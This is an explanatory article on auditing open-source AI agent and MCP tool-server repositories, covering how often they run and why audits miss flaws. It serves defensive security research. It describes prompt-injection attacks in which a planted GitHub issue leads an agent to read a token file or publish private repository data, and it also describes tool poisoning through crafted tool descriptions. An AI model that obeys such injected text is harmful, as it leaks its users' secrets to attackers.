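# Security auditing of open-source AI agent repositories when many of them cannot be run

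## Agent repositories and what a security audit looks for

Security auditing of agent repositories means examining public AI agent software for ways an outsider could make it leak data, run unwanted commands or damage files. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send a web request or run a shell command. An agent repository is a public code repository, usually on GitHub, that holds an agent, a framework for building agents, a tool server or a skill package. A tool server is a program that provides tools to agents, and a skill package is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

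These programs have wide authority. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, from coding assistants to browser automation, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. In 148, commands selected by the model could change processes, settings or files on the host machine. In 153, the reviewers saw a risk that file tools would read or write outside the intended workspace. They worked from code, configuration and documentation, so the figures describe what the agents could do, not how many projects are broken.

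### How an agent calls tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a surrounding program, called the client, gives the model a list of tools and watches its output for requests to use them. When the model requests a tool, the client has the tool run and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another request or a final answer. A tool's result can therefore affect the model's next action.

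Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets different clients use the same tool servers. Its release announcement of July 2026, from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Most measurements of how often agent repositories run come from MCP servers, and an auditor's test program drives such a server through the same steps as any other client:

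1. *Start the process.* For a server on the same machine, the client launches the program as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, an arrangement that the Model Context Protocol (2025) calls stdio.
2. *Initialise the protocol.* The client sends an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities, the server answers with its own, and the client confirms. In its 2025 form, the Model Context Protocol (2025) required this exchange before anything else.
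3. *List the tools.* In reply to `tools/list`, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs that it accepts.
4. *Call a tool.* The client sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error.

*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers steps 3 and 4, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, whose only input is a location, given as text. A call with "New York" returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The model doesn't receive the tool's code. It selects the tool from the name, description and schema, all written by the server's developer. The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

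The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 removed the requirement that a client open a session before calling a tool over the web. A single request now carries everything the server needs, as the release candidate shows in a side-by-side comparison (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client and server that use different forms cannot work together unless one of them supports both. The official TypeScript client still opens with the old handshake by default, as the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains. An auditor whose test program supports only one form will therefore record some working servers as broken.

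Skill packages have no such call sequence. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, `SKILL.md`, which opens with a name and a description and continues with free-form instructions. The directory may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates. Agents load a skill in stages. The name and description of every skill enter the model's context at startup, the full instructions follow when the agent activates the skill, and scripts and other files load only when needed for a task. A skill may contain no program. Its instructions take effect only when a model acts on them, so running such a package means running an agent that has loaded it.

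### The confused deputy

Suppose a developer gives a coding assistant two non-malicious tools, one that fetches issues from GitHub and one that reads files on the developer's machine. An attacker opens an issue on the developer's public project, which anyone on GitHub can do. The issue looks like a bug report, but in one sentence the attacker asks for the contents of the file that holds the developer's API token, "for debugging".

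The developer later asks the assistant to go through the open issues. The assistant calls the issue tool, and the attacker's sentence enters the model's context with everything else. Nothing in that context reliably separates the developer's instructions from text returned by a tool, and the model calls the file tool with the path of the token file. The file tool works as intended, opening the file with the developer's permissions and returning the contents. The secret is now in the model's context, and any later call that sends text out, such as one that posts a comment on the issue, can send it to the attacker.

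*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind to define the main risk in MCP tools. The file tool is a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker could not read the file, but the tool could, and the attacker's text reached the tool through the model.

Researchers have carried out this attack on real products. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which an issue planted in a public repository steered an agent that was using GitHub's official MCP server. The user had only asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, collected information from the user's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, and published it in a public pull request. By default, the client asks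 the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. Willison, in a separate piece also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributed the leak to the agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's instructions, and a way to send information out.

Newer products have had the same problem. Levi reported in *GitLost* that a crafted public issue could extract data from an organisation's private repositories through GitHub's own agent workflows. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* covers Novee Security's attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

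When a tool is malicious, the attacker is the tool's own developer or someone who has taken over the project. The harmful part may be in the code or in the tool's description, which the model treats as trusted context. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report on the audit framework of Tencent's Zhuque Lab, lists several such attacks, including tool poisoning, in which a crafted description steers the model's behaviour. The framework checks skill packages for the same kind of hidden instruction and for permissions broader than the skill needs.

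An ordinary coding flaw is a mistake by the developer and doesn't require dishonesty or a misled model. The standard example is path traversal, in which a server that should serve files from only one folder accepts a file name such as `../../secrets.txt` and returns a file from outside that folder. A few lines of code fix the flaw.

In practice, these cases differ in how they are fixed. A path traversal needs a patch, and a malicious tool needs to be removed. Neither remedy fits the confused deputy, because the tool works as documented. Invariant Labs stated that the GitHub leak was not a flaw in the server's code and that GitHub could not fix it with server-side patches alone. The danger comes from the combination of tools, permissions and incoming text in one agent, and an audit of a single repository covers only part of that combination. The audit can establish that a server reads local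 files and returns them to the model, but whether a stranger's text can reach that server depends on what else the user has installed.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Auditors can examine source code and configuration without running the program (static analysis), or run the program and record what it does (dynamic analysis). Static analysis can miss file access that a server has disguised from anyone reading its descriptions or doing a simple search of its code. Dynamic analysis covers only the parts of the program that the test run reaches. The framework by Yang and colleagues has one mode that reads an MCP server's source and another that probes a live server from outside.

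Running a stranger's code is dangerous because a tool started on the auditor's own machine inherits the auditor's files, credentials and network access. Auditors therefore use a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the program can reach. SandScope, a tool built by Tan and colleagues, can run suitable programs in a WebAssembly environment that exposes only chosen environment variables and one prepared directory, and blocks or mediates network traffic by default. Most existing servers are incompatible with that environment, so SandScope starts them as normal processes. Its developers advise adding a container such as Docker, because running them normally provides no comparable isolation.

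Both kinds of analysis look for a path from a source to a sink. A source is where data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive place the data may reach. In the path traversal, the source is the file name in the tool call and the sink is the operation that opens the file. In the confused deputy, the source is the token file and the sink is the tool result that goes back to the model. Older scanners, built for web applications, focus on sinks such as shells, databases and web pages. Tan and colleagues argue that response fields a model will see should also count as sinks, because text in them can both disclose a secret and steer the next action.

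An audit usually begins by reporting candidate findings, which are suspected flaws that no execution has yet confirmed. For example, a static scanner may flag a line that opens a file named in a tool call, with no visible check on the name. The check may be elsewhere in the program, or no tool call may ever reach that line. To find out, the auditor starts the server in a sandbox, places a marked file outside the permitted folder and requests it through the tool. If the marked text comes back, the auditor has reproduced the harm and confirmed the finding. If the server will not start, the finding remains a candidate.

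Confirming a confused deputy takes more setup. Invariant Labs needed a client, a model, a user request, a planted issue and a user who had stopped checking approvals. Audits of hundreds of repositories rarely recreate these conditions for each one. Dai and colleagues therefore present the many situations they recorded in which untrusted text might reach a sensitive action as candidates for review rather than vulnerabilities.

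### Which flaws get reported

Public vulnerability notices give some idea of what auditors can expect to find. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub Security Advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention language models or related software. An advisory names the affected package and versions, gives a severity, and classifies the flaw by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming errors. These were the most frequent classes:

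| Weakness | What goes wrong | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Outside input becomes part of code that the program executes | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Outside input alters a command | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | The program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, which can trigger code | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | Outside input alters a command to the operating system | 19 |
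| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Outside input runs as a script in a user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 |

These kinds of flaws are all decades older than language models, and the researchers found no new class of programming error. This helps auditors because established tools already search for such flaws.

The classification leaves out how an attacker reaches the flaw. Two annotators therefore read a random sample of 100 advisories for packages with a real or possible connection to language models, and labelled them using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission for the model) to 20, and prompt injection (input that manipulates the model) to 18. More than one label applied to 37 advisories. In one of them, attacker-controlled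 text influences a tool's arguments, which the system then passes to code that executes them. This attack combines a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its permissions) with an ordinary command injection.

The study covers only disclosed flaws, and its keyword search also returned 35 advisories for packages unrelated to language models. More importantly, advisories report defective code in a package, so they are poorly suited to leaks like the GitHub one, in which every component worked as designed. The absence of a new class of flaw is therefore weak evidence of how common confused deputies are. Shifat and colleagues similarly conclude that advisories capture the defect in the code and underrepresent the route through the model.

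### Who audits, and why running everything is not an option

Registries, which list tool servers and skill packages for others to install, must decide whether to accept an entry, attach a warning to it or take it down. A false alarm publicly damages an honest project. Researchers want to know how common a flaw is across the whole population of repositories. They must decide which repositories to examine, which findings are firm enough to send to maintainers, and how far a result extends beyond the cases tested. A company considering a tool only has to decide whether to install a particular version, and with which credentials and permissions. It can test that one server thoroughly with its own configuration, whereas a registry can't do this for thousands of entries.

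Dai and colleagues repeated their GitHub searches for agent projects in May 2026 and got 5,852 hits, including duplicates, which they filtered down to 157 projects. To run a repository, an auditor must install its dependencies, find the right start command, and often supply a database or an account with an outside service. Many repositories still fail during the build, at startup or at the first tool call. In the SandScope study, fewer than half of the repositories the researchers tried completed even a shallow scan. For the rest, the auditor has only the source code and the project's own descriptions, and the registry or company must still decide whether to accept them.

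## What it means to have run a repository

"Fewer than half" refers to execution coverage, the share of a stated set of repositories that reached a stated stage of running. An auditor can count a repository as run once its process starts, or only once it has answered a tool call. The auditor can also calculate the share from every repository on the original list, or only from those that looked worth trying. Published figures for MCP servers range from about 13% to 86%, partly because of differences in these choices.

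### The stages of running

An MCP server passes through eight stages between appearing on a list and doing whatever worries the auditor:

1. *Catalogued.* The auditor has found the server in a registry or a search result.
2. *Source obtained.* The auditor has a copy of the code. Entries with dead links or private repositories drop out here.
3. *Built.* The dependencies are installed and, in languages that need it, the code has compiled.
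4. *Started.* The process launches and keeps running.
5. *Protocol initialised.* Client and server have agreed on a protocol version.
6. *Tools listed.* The server has returned its tool list.
7. *A tool called.* The server has answered at least one tool call, with a result or an error.
8. *Risky behaviour exercised.* A call has reached the code in question, such as the line that opens a file in a test for path traversal.

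A repository can build and still not run. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an automated agent to turn the source code of MCP servers into Docker images, then checked whether each container could execute and whether the server would return its tool list. Missing settings and hard-coded file paths often prevented containers from executing. Only servers that passed both checks counted as alive.

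Stage 5 has become harder to define. Under the older rules in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), initialisation ends with the client's confirmation. If the server answers with a version that the client doesn't support, the client should disconnect, so a healthy server can fail stage 5 because of a version mismatch alone. The July 2026 revision has no such confirmation. It offers an optional request, `server/discover`, which returns the server's capabilities, but a client may skip it and go straight to the tools. The auditor therefore needs a different test for newer servers, and a first valid reply to any protocol request would be enough.

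A call may also fail to reach the code the auditor meant to test. *ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that sends a tool many generated inputs to find one that makes it misbehave. Of the servers that other scanners flagged but in which the fuzzer found nothing, about 63% failed to start, hung at startup, or rejected every input at a schema, credential or format check before the tool's own logic ran. A rejected input can still produce a reply, so an auditor who counts replies will credit a server that rejected every input with stage 7.

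Stages 5 to 7 are specific to MCP. A skill package may have no process to start, and a framework for building agents does nothing until someone writes an application with it. Nearly all the measurements below come from MCP servers, so they are weak evidence of how often agent repositories in general will run.

### What to divide by

The same server often appears in several directories, and its code also exists in forks and mirrors. Wu and colleagues collected 129,059 listings from eight directories. Merging duplicates left 56,053 distinct servers, of which 16,356 ran. Coverage was 13% of listings, or 29% of distinct servers. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the collection, in which at least 37,288 servers supported dynamic analysis after automated repair. That is at least 33% of the 113,927 entries, or 58% of the 64,611 distinct servers.

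Exclusions before the count can have an even larger effect. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well agents use tools, started with 5,588 server configurations from one marketplace. It excluded servers that needed keys for outside services, checked that the rest worked on their own, and ended with 70. A startup test on those 70 should succeed almost every time, but the result would not show how many of the other 5,518 can start.

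Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to measure how much such selection matters by testing 400 servers drawn at random from 7,258 in the official MCP registry. All were active, designed to run locally over stdio, and available through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Afsar tried each server once, without repairs or credentials, and 195 (48.8%) completed the handshake. With the same test program, 16 of 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers (66.7%) completed it.

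Afsar treats the 17.9-point gap as the size of the selection effect, but 24 hand-picked servers are too few to support that precision. Four fewer successes would have put their rate at 50%. The direction of the effect is plausible, because people who assemble such sets tend to choose servers they know work. The random draw covered only local npm servers, which made up 30.7% of the registry at the time, so its result doesn't extend to Python packages or remotely hosted servers. Afsar also tested with the older handshake after the July 2026 revision, so any server that supported only the new form would have counted as a failure.

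### SandScope's 100 repositories

Tan and colleagues chose the repositories for their SandScope study from GitHub search results for MCP-related names, topics and languages, ranked by stars. They removed duplicates, software development kits, documentation, registries, curated lists and client libraries, and kept the top 100. The sample therefore contains only popular projects.

SandScope resolved 91 of the 100 as targets for dynamic scanning. For each target it attempted the build, startup, protocol initialisation, tool listing and tool calls. Nineteen repositories failed at the build, 31 at startup or initialisation, and 6 at a tool call or through a timeout. The other 35 completed the scan. Subtracting the failures in order gives the number that passed each point:

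| Point passed | Repositories | Share of all 100 | Share of the 91 resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved as a target | 91 | 91% | 100% |
| Built | 72 | 72% | 79.1% |
| Started and initialised | 41 | 41% | 45.1% |
| Completed the shallow scan | 35 | 35% | 38.5% |

The 35% and the 38.5% in the last row describe the same 35 repositories, but the higher figure excludes from the total the nine repositories that SandScope could not resolve. A registry that wants to know how much of a popular list it could test should use 35%, while 38.5% is more useful to a developer who wants to know how SandScope performs on repositories it can resolve. If running were defined as starting up, the same data would give 45%.

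The table also shows where repositories failed. Of the 91 targets, 72 (79%) built. Of those, 41 (57%) started and initialised, and 35 of the 41 (85%) completed the scan, which is 38.5% of all targets. Startup had the lowest success rate, so a team that wanted to test more repositories would gain most by working on that stage.

Completing the scan was a fairly lenient standard. SandScope records a failed tool call and usually carries on, so some calls to a server that completed the scan may have returned only errors. The result was also not fully repeatable. When Tan and colleagues tested the 35 repositories again with more carefully chosen calls, 33 ran.

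The scan finished on 28 of 42 dedicated MCP servers (66.7%) but only 7 of 49 looser MCP-related projects (14.3%). The looser projects often contain examples, libraries or partial integrations, with no obvious program to launch. Every dedicated server that started also finished the scan, but 6 of the 13 looser projects that started failed at a call or timed out. The overall rate therefore depends largely on the mix of the two groups. If the sample had contained 70 dedicated servers and 21 looser projects, with the same success rate in each group, overall coverage would have been about 55%.

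### MCP-FSD's 21,097 listings

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, worked on a much larger scale. Their framework, MCP-FSD, searches for MCP servers that an attacker could use to read files outside the server's proper scope. It began with listings from nine registries:

| Step | Servers | Share of all listings |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in a registry | 21,097 | 100% |
| Open-source | 17,919 | 84.9% |
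| Selected for a startup attempt | 7,222 | 34.2% |
| Triaged after startup and tool discovery | 4,806 | 22.8% |
| With results from static analysis | 4,292 | 20.3% |

The largest reduction came before MCP-FSD tried to start any servers, when the researchers removed 10,697 of the open-source listings because they were forks, archived repositories, remotely hosted servers or entries whose code was unavailable. Excluding forks and remote servers is easy to defend, since a fork may duplicate a server already in the set and a remote server cannot be started on the auditor's machine. Excluding archived projects is harder to defend, because people may still have them installed.

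A language model then triaged the servers that started and disclosed their tools, sorting them by function. The 4,806 servers in the final triage set are 67% of those selected for a startup attempt, 27% of the open-source listings and 23% of all listings. A reader who sees only the 67% could mistake it for a rate among all public MCP servers.

In the last row of the table, static analysis covered fewer servers than startup did, because Huang and colleagues applied it only to the triaged servers whose code they could download and parse. That left out 514 triaged servers, as well as the roughly 2,400 servers that had been selected for startup but never reached triage. Static analysis in this study therefore did not make up for the servers that would not start.

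Huang and colleagues describe their filtering process as selective. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started successfully, and 97% of the servers remaining after that step were written for Node (a system for running JavaScript outside a browser) or in Python. They therefore limit their estimates to open-source servers that run locally.

### Why the two studies disagree about Python

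Both studies broke down their results by programming language:

| Language or platform | Tan and colleagues: completed the shallow scan | Huang and colleagues: started |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 86.3% |
| Node (npm) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 72.7% |
| C#/.NET | not reported | 34.2% |
| Go | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 23.5% |
| Rust | 0 of 2 | 11.9% |

Go and Rust did poorly in both, although Tan and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from two Rust projects. The two Python figures are 53 points apart, and Python and Node rank in the opposite order.

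Different definitions of success may explain part of the gap, but they cannot explain most of it. Success in SandScope required getting through the tool calls, while MCP-FSD's figure is for startup. Only six repositories in the whole SandScope sample failed at the call or timeout stage, so even if all six were Python projects, counting them as successes would raise the Python rate only to 14 of 24, or 58%.

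Chance cannot explain the gap between 33% and 86% either. An estimate from 24 projects is imprecise, but if they were a random sample, the 95% interval around 33% would run from about 18% to 53%, well below 86%.

The choice of repositories probably matters more. Over half of SandScope's targets were loosely related projects, and many of these had no clear way to start. MCP-FSD took its entries from registries that list projects as servers, and it removed archived and unavailable code before calculating a startup rate. SandScope's comparable filtering removed libraries and documentation but kept the partial integrations.

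Better-matched samples might still leave a gap, since even SandScope's dedicated servers reached only 67% across all languages. The two tools also install dependencies and find the start command differently, which may have favoured MCP-FSD. Neither group ran its tool on the other's repositories, so the published results cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the sample.

The comparison reverses with a different denominator. MCP-FSD's triage set is 27% of the open-source listings it found, while SandScope completed scans for 35% of its 100 repositories. This doesn't make SandScope the better tool, because MCP-FSD's listings included remote services that it never tried to start, and SandScope's repositories had already been filtered.

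### Breadth, depth and classes of flaw

Execution coverage counts the repositories an audit reached, but it doesn't measure how much of each program's behaviour the audit exercised. The 195 working servers in Afsar's sample had a median of 8 tools, but one had 300. If one answered call is enough to count a server as run, a server with 8 tools and a server with 300 count the same, though the auditor would have tried an eighth of the tools in one and a three-hundredth in the other.

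Software testers measure the depth of a test by how much of the program's code ran, which they also call coverage. *ToFu* measures it by counting edges, which are distinct steps from one piece of code to another. In a long campaign over 34 servers, 73% of tools reached 90% of their final edge count within the first minute. But one tool in a fantasy-football server went from 187 edges to 495 during a 24-hour run. Of the eight tools run for that long, five gained coverage after the first minute, but none did after about an hour.

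A count that stops rising shows that the fuzzer has stopped finding new code. Much more code may remain behind a login or an input format that the fuzzer never produces. The counts also cannot be used to rank servers, because the Python counts include the libraries loaded with the server, while the JavaScript counts include only the server's own files. The study therefore does not compare coverage between tools or languages.

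For skill packages, depth can be measured against the documentation. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), five combinations of agent and model attempted the same 87 tasks three times. A language model then judged which of the skills' documented behaviours each run had tested, counting a behaviour even if the agent carried it out incorrectly. On average, every combination tested less than half of the documented behaviours, with coverage ranging from 39% to 46%.

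Coverage tended to be higher on tasks that agents passed, but the agents that passed the most tasks did not have the highest coverage overall. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 53% of tasks and covered 39% of the documented behaviour. OpenHands, an open-source agent, passed only 33% with DeepSeek V4 Flash but covered 44%. Measuring coverage against documented behaviour also leaves a serious gap in a security audit. If a script in the package secretly uploads files, the documentation won't mention it, so an audit could reach 100% coverage without testing that behaviour.

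An audit can be broad and deep and still look for only one kind of flaw. *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), OpenAI's guide to building a security review with AI agents, makes this point about static scanners. It uses "complete coverage" to mean that the scanners examined all the selected files, and notes that this doesn't mean they checked for every type of vulnerability. The worked example uses five files from two deliberately vulnerable projects, and Semgrep, one of the two scanners, applies just five rules to them. The review stops if a scanner misses a file, but it has no such safeguard for a type of flaw that none of the rules describes.

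The same limit applies to programs that run. MCP-FSD's main static rules all concern file paths and links, and when it selects flaws for dynamic testing, it favours those that return the contents of a file over those that only write files or run shell commands. A server could produce no findings and still be open to command injection, one of the most common weaknesses in published advisories. Huang and colleagues say they did not systematically test for unauthorised creation, modification or deletion of files.

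*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an audit of fewer servers for a wider range of flaws. It tested MCP servers already on the internet for ten categories of vulnerability. Four measurement runs in July 2026 produced 972 sightings of active servers, or about 640 servers after repeats were removed. Of these, 414 received the full dynamic audit. That is 65% of the servers confirmed as active, and about 2% of the more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints that Censys, an internet-scanning company, had estimated two months earlier.

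Neither percentage is comparable with SandScope's 38.5%, because the internet audit covered only servers that someone had already built, configured and started. Its denominator therefore excludes repositories that fail at any of those stages.

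## Why repositories fail to run and how much automated setup recovers

An auditor who starts from a public repository has to supply the dependencies, settings and credentials that a deployed server already has. The code and documentation often contain enough information to work out the right packages and commands, and AI agents now do much of that work. If the software also needs an account with a private service, the auditor has to get that elsewhere.

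### Causes of failure

| Cause | What happens | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or drifting dependencies | Installation stops, or a newer library breaks the code | Usually repair it by adding packages or choosing compatible versions |
| No clear entry point | The auditor cannot tell which command starts the program | Find the command, if there is a program to start |
| Absent credentials | The program exits at startup, or a service refuses its requests | Open a test account, or use a fake value |
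| Paid model access | An agent has no model to choose its actions | Pay for access, or use another model |
| External services | A database or remote service is unavailable | Run a local copy or an imitation |
| Hardware | The machine lacks a suitable graphics processor or operating system | Rent or emulate it |
| Unusual protocol behaviour | Client and server cannot exchange messages | Adapt the test client or put a converter in between |
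| A defect in the project | The code fails even in a correct environment | Patch it, which changes the program under audit |

Dependencies drift because many projects don't fix the exact version of every library they use. An installation command that worked last year may now fetch different code. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The function has the same name and is called the same way in versions 1 and 2, but its internal constraints differ, so the error appears only when the program runs.

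One remedy is to install only library versions that existed on a chosen date. SetupAgent, described in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025), does this to run old code. A security audit that does the same tests older libraries than someone installing the project today would get. Those older libraries may contain flaws that their developers have since fixed, so the auditor should record which versions the test used.

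Maintainers' own instructions are not always enough to get a repository running. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue. A Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container, can also stop working as the software it depends on changes. *Taming the Drift* (2026), a paper on repairing Dockerfiles, notes that the file alone may not be enough to reproduce a build, because some settings come from the maintainers' build system.

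Credentials and model access matter more for running complete agents than for running MCP servers, which can list and run their tools without a language model. Dai and colleagues reviewed 157 agent projects, all of which use a model because that was a condition of inclusion. In 155 of them, they also saw a risk of keys, login tokens or similar secrets leaking through the configuration, so nearly all of these projects handle secrets. Startup rates for MCP servers are therefore probably higher than an auditor would get for complete agents.

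A program may also depend on other software and services. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) contrasts a single Docker image that can run a repository's tests with a full system, which may need databases, message brokers, secrets and persistent storage. Hardware can be just as difficult to set up. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to install the software behind 51 research papers. Five of the tasks required building a custom Linux kernel and starting it in a virtual machine, and the average success rate on those five was 24%.

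Protocol and path problems are easier to fix. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) uses a converter to make stdio servers available over HTTP, and maps file paths so that a server can find its programs, settings and workspace inside the container.

### Fake credentials, mocked services and stand-in models

Suppose a weather server won't start without an API key. If it checks only that the key is present, a fake key will let it start and list its tools. But when the auditor calls `get_weather`, the weather service rejects the key, so the call tests the error handling but not the code that handles a forecast.

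Fake keys are better for finding leaks. Tan and colleagues designed SandScope to place unique values, which don't have to be working keys, in selected environment variables and files. If one of these values appears in a tool's output, the tool has exposed it, and the auditor can tell which source it came from.

To test the forecast code, the auditor can write a mock, a small program that imitates the weather service and accepts any key. The mock can also return hostile text, which is hard to get from a real service on demand. But the auditor has to guess how the real service behaves. If a mock of a file-storage service returns another user's document when the real one would refuse, the auditor will report a harm that cannot occur. The auditor will also miss a real harm if the mock leaves out a field where attackers could plant instructions. For common databases, running a local copy of the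 real software avoids most of this guesswork, though an empty database still leaves code untested.

A stand-in model may be a cheaper model or a script that issues fixed tool calls. A script can show that an agent would run a destructive command without asking the user if a model requested one, but not how often the agent's usual model would request one. Another real model makes its own choices, but they may differ greatly from the usual model's. In DeployBench, Wang and colleagues changed only the model, keeping the agent software, tools, prompts and budgets the same, and success rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%. Those figures measure skill at installation, but resistance to planted instructions could vary just as much, so an attack that fails against a stand-in may still succeed against the agent's usual model.

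### How a setup agent works

Before language models, researchers who wanted to run many repositories relied on fixed scripts for the common cases. One such pipeline started with 66,042 repositories and managed to run the tests of 228, according to Bouzenia and Pradel (2024), in *You Name It, I Run It*. Their own system, ExecutionAgent, is a setup agent: a language model with access to a terminal, whose task is to install a project and run its tests. It works in a loop:

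1. *Read the project.* The agent identifies the main programming language, looks for the scripts that maintainers use for automatic builds, and searches the web for installation instructions. It also asks a language model for ten guidelines on setting up projects in that language.
2. *Propose a command.* The model chooses the next step from this material and a summary of the commands so far.
3. *Run it in a container.* The command may install a package, open a file or start the tests.
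4. *Read the result.* A model shortens the output to the relevant parts, such as an error about a missing compiler.
5. *Revise.* The summary goes into the next prompt, and the model proposes another command.

ExecutionAgent allows 40 commands per attempt and three attempts per project, and carries lessons from a failed attempt into the next. A successful run produces two scripts, one that creates the container and one that builds the project and runs its tests, so other people can repeat the setup without the agent. The average project took 74 minutes and cost $0.16 in model fees.

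Failed repairs can make things worse because a half-finished installation leaves behind packages that conflict with later ones. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier agent that failed to install a smart-home project because of a dependency conflict. The agent repeated similar commands, switched to a different installer, and ended up with the wrong versions and a series of new errors. The SetupX system saves a snapshot of the container before trying a fix and can go back several steps if the fix fails. It also keeps a database of past errors and the commands that solved them, for use on other repositories.

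MEnvAgent (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saves time by adapting environments it has already built for other versions of the same repository. It needed 43% less time per task than SWE-Factory, the strongest competing system in the comparison. Chen and colleagues used several cooperating agents to build, diagnose and repair each MCP server, then checked the result by exchanging real protocol messages with it.

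### How often setup succeeds

| Study | Sample | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and Pradel (ExecutionAgent) | 50 projects in 14 languages | The project's tests run | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Eliseeva and colleagues (EnvBench) | 329 Python repositories | A static check finds no missing imports | 6.69% |
| Eliseeva and colleagues (EnvBench) | 665 Java and Kotlin repositories | The project compiles | 29.47% |
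| Vergopoulos and colleagues (SetupAgent) | 2,377 Python repositories | At least 95% of tests pass | 514 (21.6%) |
| Zhou and colleagues (SetupX) | 100 Python repositories | A separate check finds no failure caused by the setup | 92% |
| Guo and colleagues (MEnvAgent) | 1,000 tasks from 200 repositories in 10 languages | Selected tests pass | 49.0% |
| Wang and colleagues (DeployBench) | 51 research projects | A hidden test runs an experiment from the paper | 7.8% to 51.0%, depending on the model |

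The results in the first four rows are dated. The best EnvBench results, for instance, came from GPT-4o. They were also low because Eliseeva and colleagues had excluded every repository that a simple installation script could set up. That script had worked for 62 of 391 Python repositories and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin repositories. Counting those, the script and the best agent together would have set up about 21% of the Python repositories and 52% of the others. An auditor should therefore try the simple script first and use the agent only on the repositories where it fails.

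SetupX drew its 100 repositories from the same Python pool, but some of the increase from 6.69% to 92% comes from differences in the sample and the test. Zhou and colleagues kept only repositories with tests that they could detect. EnvBench counts any unresolved import as a failure, even of an optional package, whereas SetupX's check excuses optional packages. SetupX also used the same model for setup and checking, so the model might make the same mistake twice. Still, even if all 229 of the remaining repositories had failed, 92 successes would be 28% of the pool, about four times the earlier rate.

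DeployBench is harder, partly because each agent had to start from a bare machine, without Docker, and finish within 10 to 60 minutes. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, completing 26 of the 51 tasks. Wang and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that every project could run, so the agents were responsible for all the failures. Auditors don't have that assurance about the repositories they sample, and nobody could run some of them.

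Even recent comparisons use older models. *EnvAgent* (2026), published in November, compares its setup agent with the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code on 54 repositories. Codex and Claude Code ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so the comparison probably understates what a general coding agent can do now. The models tested in DeployBench also have successors now.

None of these benchmarks is a sample of agent repositories. The closest evidence comes from MCPZoo, where the runnable share of distinct servers rose from 29% to at least 58% between the two releases. The collection also grew and the repair method changed, so better repair may not explain the whole rise. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) started with 1,461 MCP repositories downloaded from npm and had 515 (35%) left after removing those that failed to deploy.

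Auditors may be able to skip the repair work by using the MCPZoo servers that already run. When Wu and colleagues first released MCPZoo, they opened 15 servers for public trial and offered wider access on request. Applicants needed the endorsement of a faculty member or permanent researcher, could not use the servers commercially, and might need extra approval for security tests beyond harmless interaction. Those terms suit university researchers better than registries or companies.

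### From installing to testing the risky code

The results also depend heavily on how each benchmark tests for success. EnvBench's Python test checks whether the required packages are present, so it cannot detect a missing data file or a wrong value that stops the program just after launch.

DeployBench requires the program to perform its intended function. One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. The hidden test trains a model for three steps on 64 examples and checks for a file that only the method's central component produces. An agent that only imported the library or ran a toy example would fail.

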